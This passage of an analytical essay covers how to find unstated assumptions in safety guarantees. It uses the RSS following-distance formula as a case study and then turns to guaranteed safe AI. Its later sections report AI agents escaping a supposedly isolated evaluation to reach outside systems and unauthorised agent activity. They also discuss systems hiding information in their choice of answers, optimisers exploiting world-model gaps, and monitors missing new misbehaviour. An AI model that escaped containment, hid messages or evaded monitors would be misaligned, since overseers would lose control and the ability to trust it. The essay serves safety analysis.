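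In most of the reasons on the list, someone else is at fault. People in the experiments on pre-mortems also tended to blame others. Under the full model, the driver who cut in and the person who didn't tie down the load are at fault, so it is easy to dismiss both crashes as irrelevant to a promise never to cause an accident. The passenger would still want both on the list, so an auditor has to decide whether the guarantee is about blame or harm before deciding which assumptions are missing from it.

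### Comparing the results with the published gaps

This exercise illustrates the techniques, but it isn't evidence of what share of unstated assumptions they would find. Anyone who has read the critique by Koopman and colleagues knows the answers and can steer each technique towards them. A fair test would need auditors who had never seen the critique.

With that caution, the results compare like this:

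| Gap | Technique that led to it here | Do Koopman and colleagues have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The front car stops against an obstacle | Assumption-based planning, key assumptions check | Yes, a falling boulder |
| A fallen load blocks the road | Assumption-based planning, pre-mortem | Partly, as debris or a slippery spill |
| Grip changes during the stop | Assumption-based planning | Yes |
| The rear car's brakes are weaker than assured | Key assumptions check | Yes |
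| The road slopes | Key assumptions check | Yes |
| A car cuts in, or the front car swerves to reveal another | Pre-mortem | Yes |
| A vehicle pushes the car from behind | Pre-mortem | No |
| Part of a load sticks out behind the front vehicle | Pre-mortem | No |
| A bend in the road uses up some of the tyres' grip | None | Yes |
| The formula fails if the rear car has the better brakes | None | Yes |

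Koopman and colleagues offer their assumption-breaking events as examples, so their list shouldn't be treated as complete. The spill they mention is of slime eels, which make the road slippery. Intel paid for the research, one of the three authors worked there, and the paper comes from a joint project to test and improve RSS. Such a team has access and expertise, but it may also share some of the designers' habits of thought.

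The bend is missing from the middle column only because nobody asked about it. A group that challenged the braking premise for long enough would probably identify the bend.

Unlike the others, the last gap is in the mathematics. If we swap the brakes in the example, so that the rear car can always brake at 8 m/s² or more and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives −12.9 m. This counts as zero, so the formula allows the rear car to drive at 108 km/h while touching the car ahead. It would crash as soon as the front car braked. The rear car needs a gap of 9.6 m, because it closes by 3.5 m before it reacts and by another 6.1 m before its better brakes slow it to the front car's speed.

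The formula compares only where the two cars would come to rest. A rear car with good brakes stops in a shorter distance, so its final position can be behind the front car's even if it would have had to pass through the front car to get there. The proof rules out this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard, but the statement of the formula omits that condition. Koopman and colleagues first confirmed the formula by deriving it again from stopping distances, which missed the flaw because it also compared only final positions. They found the flaw when they modelled the two cars' movements on a computer, and they published a corrected formula.

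None of the three techniques would readily find this flaw, but a verifier should, because the proof fails without the condition. The pump's proof failed in the same way without the premise about the starting dose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars following RSS in a single direction of travel do not collide. It also runs the resulting code in simulation to see where the cars' behaviour departs from the model.

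Koopman and colleagues handle changing conditions by dividing them into many small sets, such as dry level roads and icy hills, and proving the rule for the worst case in each. They calculate that at 25 m/s a car needs a following distance of 40.5 m when both cars have good grip, but about 695 m when it is on ice and the car ahead isn't. The car then has to judge which set of conditions it is in. An auditor can test whether it has picked the right set, and that one assumption replaces many about tyres and weather. The method doesn't cover conditions outside all the sets, though they propose a cautious fallback for when the car notices that it is in such conditions.

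Some readers of a blog post did something like an audit of RSS without a formal technique. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* presented RSS as an example of how provable safety could work in the physical world. It originally said that if other cars followed the rules, a car using RSS would have accidents only if its sensors were wrong. One reader objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians don't follow the model. The author replied that slippery roads were a matter for ordinary engineering analysis, but added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. He also changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents.

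The words in square brackets came from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who suggested in the comments that researchers should state their assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how far they can reduce them. But a shorter list is a sign of progress only if it is complete. An incomplete list may be short just because nobody has looked very hard, and this one was shortest before readers commented. Another reader asked about oil from a truck that tips over by accident, which the amended list still doesn't clearly cover.

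## Would the techniques carry over to guarantees about advanced AI?

The proof about following distance covers two cars and about half a dozen quantities. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, want proofs about capable AI systems that run electrical grids or supply chains. Researchers disagree about whether this is feasible, largely because they disagree about how much a world model can safely leave out.

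### Is the gap between model and world too wide?

The critics Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds argue that the danger lies in the gap between the model and the world, which no proof covers. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had no internal errors in its design. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

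The critics also doubt that anyone can model the threats that worry people most. They say scientists would have to simulate a new virus and a human body in detail over several years to predict what the virus would do to people. In 2022, simulating a single very simple cell for 20 minutes was about the limit.

Defenders reply that the model behind a guarantee only has to be true, which is easier to achieve than precision. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, a cautious model could reject any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell. Nobody would have to simulate a body to predict illness, although the rule would exclude some useful gene therapies.

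This answers the objection about complexity well, but it adds the assumption that harm begins with a virus entering a cell. The critics had already mentioned that a genetic sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it into a cell by gene editing. So a cautious model can also omit something load-bearing, but its premises are few and simple enough for a group to challenge one at a time.

Defenders also repeat the argument that a world model makes its assumptions explicit, but this is true only of the assumptions that somebody put into it. For the rest, defenders rely partly on a runtime monitor, which switches the system to a cautious backup when events differ from the model's predictions. A monitor can catch the failure of an assumption nobody had thought of, if the failure affects something the monitor measures and leaves enough time to act.

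The critics seem right that a proof can't close the gap. But testing leaves a gap too, so their argument supports auditing a guarantee's assumptions more than doing without the guarantee. It is still unclear whether techniques meant for plans and intelligence judgments would work on a capable AI system.

### A system that finds the omission first

When an AI system searches for high-scoring actions, the cases its world model gets wrong may be the ones that appear to score best, so the search may select them. By contrast, a patient who puts on a second insulin pump does so by accident, and the mistake does not improve the first pump's results.

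Suppose a verifier has accepted 10,000 actions as safe and is wrong about one of them because of a missing assumption. A system that chose among them at random would have about a 1% chance of picking the bad one in 100 decisions. But the bad action might score highest, perhaps because it saves effort by damaging something the model leaves out. A system that searches thoroughly and always takes the highest-scoring action would then pick it straight away, even if it had no hostility to people.

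It also undermines the usual way of discounting a guarantee for doubt about its model. The bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$ needs a value for $\epsilon$, the chance that the model is wrong at each step. An estimate based on how often the model has been wrong in the past can be far too low once a system is choosing which situations to enter.

Planners and analysts have some experience of opponents who exploit what they have overlooked, as Sadat did in 1973. But an analyst can usually hope to understand a human opponent's options. If an AI system is better than its auditors at finding options, the auditors may be unable to imagine the action that would break the guarantee.

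Perhaps the best reply is to give the system less choice. Defenders propose requiring it to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers would be acceptable, its choice among them can carry up to $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, which it could use to bring about something nobody asked for. Few practical tasks have only one correct answer, but the defenders would settle for a limit on the number of bits.

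This deals well with a system that hides something in its choice of answer. It doesn't help if the only correct answer is harmful, because the proof of correctness depends on the same world model and so has the same omissions.

Developers can also use the system's ability to search for flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape their closed training environments. This resembles a pre-mortem in which the participants try to cause the failure instead of imagining it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them.

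In the same month, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Searches like these can reveal weaknesses missing from a list, but they can't prove that none remain, and a search by today's model may miss what a more capable successor would find.

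### More assumptions than a workshop can list

RAND considered 2,000 assumptions clearly too many for a plan. Suppose the world model of an electrical grid contains 10,000. A team that listed one every three and a half minutes, as fast as the Savannah River teams listed risks, would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to list them all before challenging any.

If the world model is learned from data, it may not be possible to read its assumptions from it. A person can inspect the engineer's equation for insulin to see what it rules out, but a neural network with billions of numbers has no single line to inspect. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a University of York post, that learned world models are good at prediction but don't typically represent operational assumptions, limits on uncertainty or safety constraints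 explicitly, and that these often remain outside the model.

Zou gives the example of a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision. Engineers who want assurance need to know how a drop in visibility itself affects safety. The correlation in past data might reflect something else, such as drivers going out in fog only when they are in a hurry. An auditor would have to notice that the guarantee assumes the correlation is causal.

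Zou also warns that the perception software, planning software, simulations, monitors and safety argument may each interpret the operating limits differently. RAND's search for a missing "therefore" might be useful here. If the simulations assume visibility of at least 100 metres, but the planning software lets the car keep driving when visibility is only 60 metres, somebody comparing the two should be able to find the mismatch without understanding every number in the neural network.

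Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have a reasonable answer to the problem of opaque models. They want experts to write the world model in a mathematical language that people can read, with an AI system suggesting additions and counterexamples. They also want the model to leave out irrelevant detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on its bat with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This simplification replaces many assumptions about the rubber with the single assumption that the springs behave enough like it.

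Engineers can test that assumption, so this is an attractive way to shorten a list. But the robot's designers had no proven limit on the error, and if the springs were wrong, the robot lost a point. A guarantee for a grid would need a proven limit that holds even in unusual conditions, where engineers have the least data to check it.

### Imagining failures nobody has seen

Experience helps people find unstated assumptions. A nurse who has seen patients forget to remove an old insulin pump is more likely to consider that a patient might be wearing a second one, and the critics of the self-driving proof, like everyone else, knew about icy roads. Nobody has experience of AI systems more capable than any that exist, so a team holding a pre-mortem on one has much less to draw on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, concedes that safety arguments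 for AI may fall short of the rigour that the aviation and nuclear industries expect, because each gain in capability brings new kinds of complexity.

However, people can know a lot about the setting without knowing the AI system. Defenders say their approach suits fields that scientists understand well, and they do not recommend it for chatbots, whose effects depend on open-ended conversation. Grid engineers, for example, know how grids fail, whether a person or an AI controls them. The planners' techniques are also meant for things that haven't happened yet. The Army 21 team was looking thirty years ahead, and Klein designed the pre-mortem for projects that have barely begun.

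This reply is stronger for equipment than for people. Grid operators may misread an alarm or trust the AI system too much, and in the Finnish study of industrial accidents, safety methods were least likely to identify factors in people's actions and in management. Operators' experience with older control software may not predict how they will behave around a system that is nearly always right.

Experience with AI agents is also accumulating, mostly from things going wrong. The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each incident probably contradicts an assumption somebody had made. Auditors could use these cases as prompts when looking for assumptions. They could also test how often teams that haven't heard of an incident find the assumption that failed.

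People applying these techniques to advanced AI would still be learning from today's systems. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training require monitors to have high recall for known types of misbehaviour. A monitor could fully meet that requirement and still miss a new type.

### Relying on a guarantee in advance

An army can often revise a plan after a surprise, but people who rely on a safety guarantee may get no warning before the disaster it was supposed to rule out.

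Defenders suggest making guarantees short. A verifier could certify the system for an hour, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless somebody renewed the certificate. If the world model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong at each step, and a step takes five minutes, the bound is about 99.99% for an hour and about 35% for a year. But a system that is recertified every hour for a year takes just as many steps as one certified for the whole year. Hourly certificates make the year safer only if what people learn during an hour can lead them to refuse the next certificate.

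Another proposal pairs the capable controller with a simpler one that engineers already trust. The verifier checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety from the state it will be in two steps ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. The verifier therefore doesn't have to show that everything the capable controller does is safe.

This makes the proof much easier and lets people benefit from a system they don't fully understand. The self-driving proof works similarly, since it allows any driving until the gap becomes unsafe, when the car must brake. But its formula relied on a stretch of road that a fallen load might block. That weakness matters here because the verifier uses the world model to decide what the backup could recover from, so a missing assumption can cause both the capable controller and the backup to fail.

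Sometimes there is no safe state to return to. A pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered, and no backup can undo the spread of a virus or the leak of a secret. When a harm can't be reversed, the assumptions have to be right before the system acts.

### The isolation that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems from an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI has since said that it should not rely on isolation alone. It has also said that one of its teams saw instances of disallowed internet access in late May, but that the company did not yet understand what they implied for containment.

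The assumption that the agents could not reach real systems was load-bearing, vulnerable and false. It is much less clear that it was unstated, because somebody had decided to disallow internet access and so had thought about it. The company would have learned nothing new from a technique that only added "the agents are isolated" to a list of assumptions.

Checking the assumption would have been more useful. In RAND's terms, the access in May was a signpost. If the group had named it in a plan beforehand, they could also have specified who had to respond and how. In a key assumptions check, analysts ask what information would show a premise to be false, so it might have prompted the same preparation. Neither method would have worked if the group had written down an answer and forgotten it.

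Still, "the agents are isolated" is nearly as broad as "the world model is accurate". It depends on several narrower assumptions, including that staff who noticed a breach would recognise its importance and tell the people who could stop the tests. By OpenAI's account, that assumption did not hold. It could easily have gone unwritten, because it is about the organisation and not the software. So the incident looks mainly like a failure to check a known assumption, possibly made worse by one that was missing from the list. An audit that only looks for unstated assumptions would address the smaller part of the problem.

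### Who asks for assumptions now?

Most current requirements concern the safety case, the kind of assurance case that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses for frontier AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute published safety case templates in 2024, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Cases*. A template can prompt a developer to write down assumptions, but someone still has to find them.

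In its September statement, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

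OpenAI also appears to be the clearest example of a developer adopting one of the planners' techniques, at least in name. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "Dissents (pre-mortems)" among the items in the guidelines. According to the post, a staff member who did not write the safety case looks for holes in it and independently assesses the risk in a written report. The team responsible for the training run has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders in research and safety and to the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

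OpenAI's version differs from Klein's procedure, in which the whole team explains an imagined failure. A single dissenter who looks for flaws in an argument is closer to a devil's advocate, and appointing one can backfire. The torpedo experiment is only weak evidence for OpenAI's version, because it tested whole teams using the pre-mortem. But a written dissent that requires an answer is harder to ignore than the lists made by the game developers who kept their overcomplicated designs.

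The company could easily bring the two closer by having three people write dissents independently, each starting from the premise that the run had caused serious harm. This would produce more ideas, and if the dissents overlapped little, the company would have good reason to keep looking.

thezvi's list also includes "Residual risk completeness", and he adds that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern". He doesn't elaborate there, but presumably he worries that a developer will name some risks, deal with each of them and treat the result as safe. The guidelines do allow for omissions to be discovered. 卜 reports that if somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must start its procedure for pausing every affected training run.

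Outsiders are beginning to check these arguments. In November 2026, OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but says it falls short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

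- training did not give models an incentive for it
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it while the company used them internally
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Testing named claims is a good way to avoid repeating the failure of 2026, when people kept relying on an assumption after there was evidence against it. But it isn't a way to search for missing assumptions. All four claims could be true of a model that does serious harm by mistake, without trying to subvert anything, so a safety case that relied on them would also need premises about competence.

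Apollo's access to researchers should help, since RAND also found assumptions by talking to the people who wrote the plans. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The public report could therefore omit an assumption that Apollo learned about in an interview. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and it intends to list the questions it could not assess.

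Wider requirements are at an early stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. They leave open how this would be enforced and what role governments would play. Such a standard could require developers to publish their assumptions and let outsiders search for more, or it could accept a demonstration that covers only the dangers the developer has thought of.
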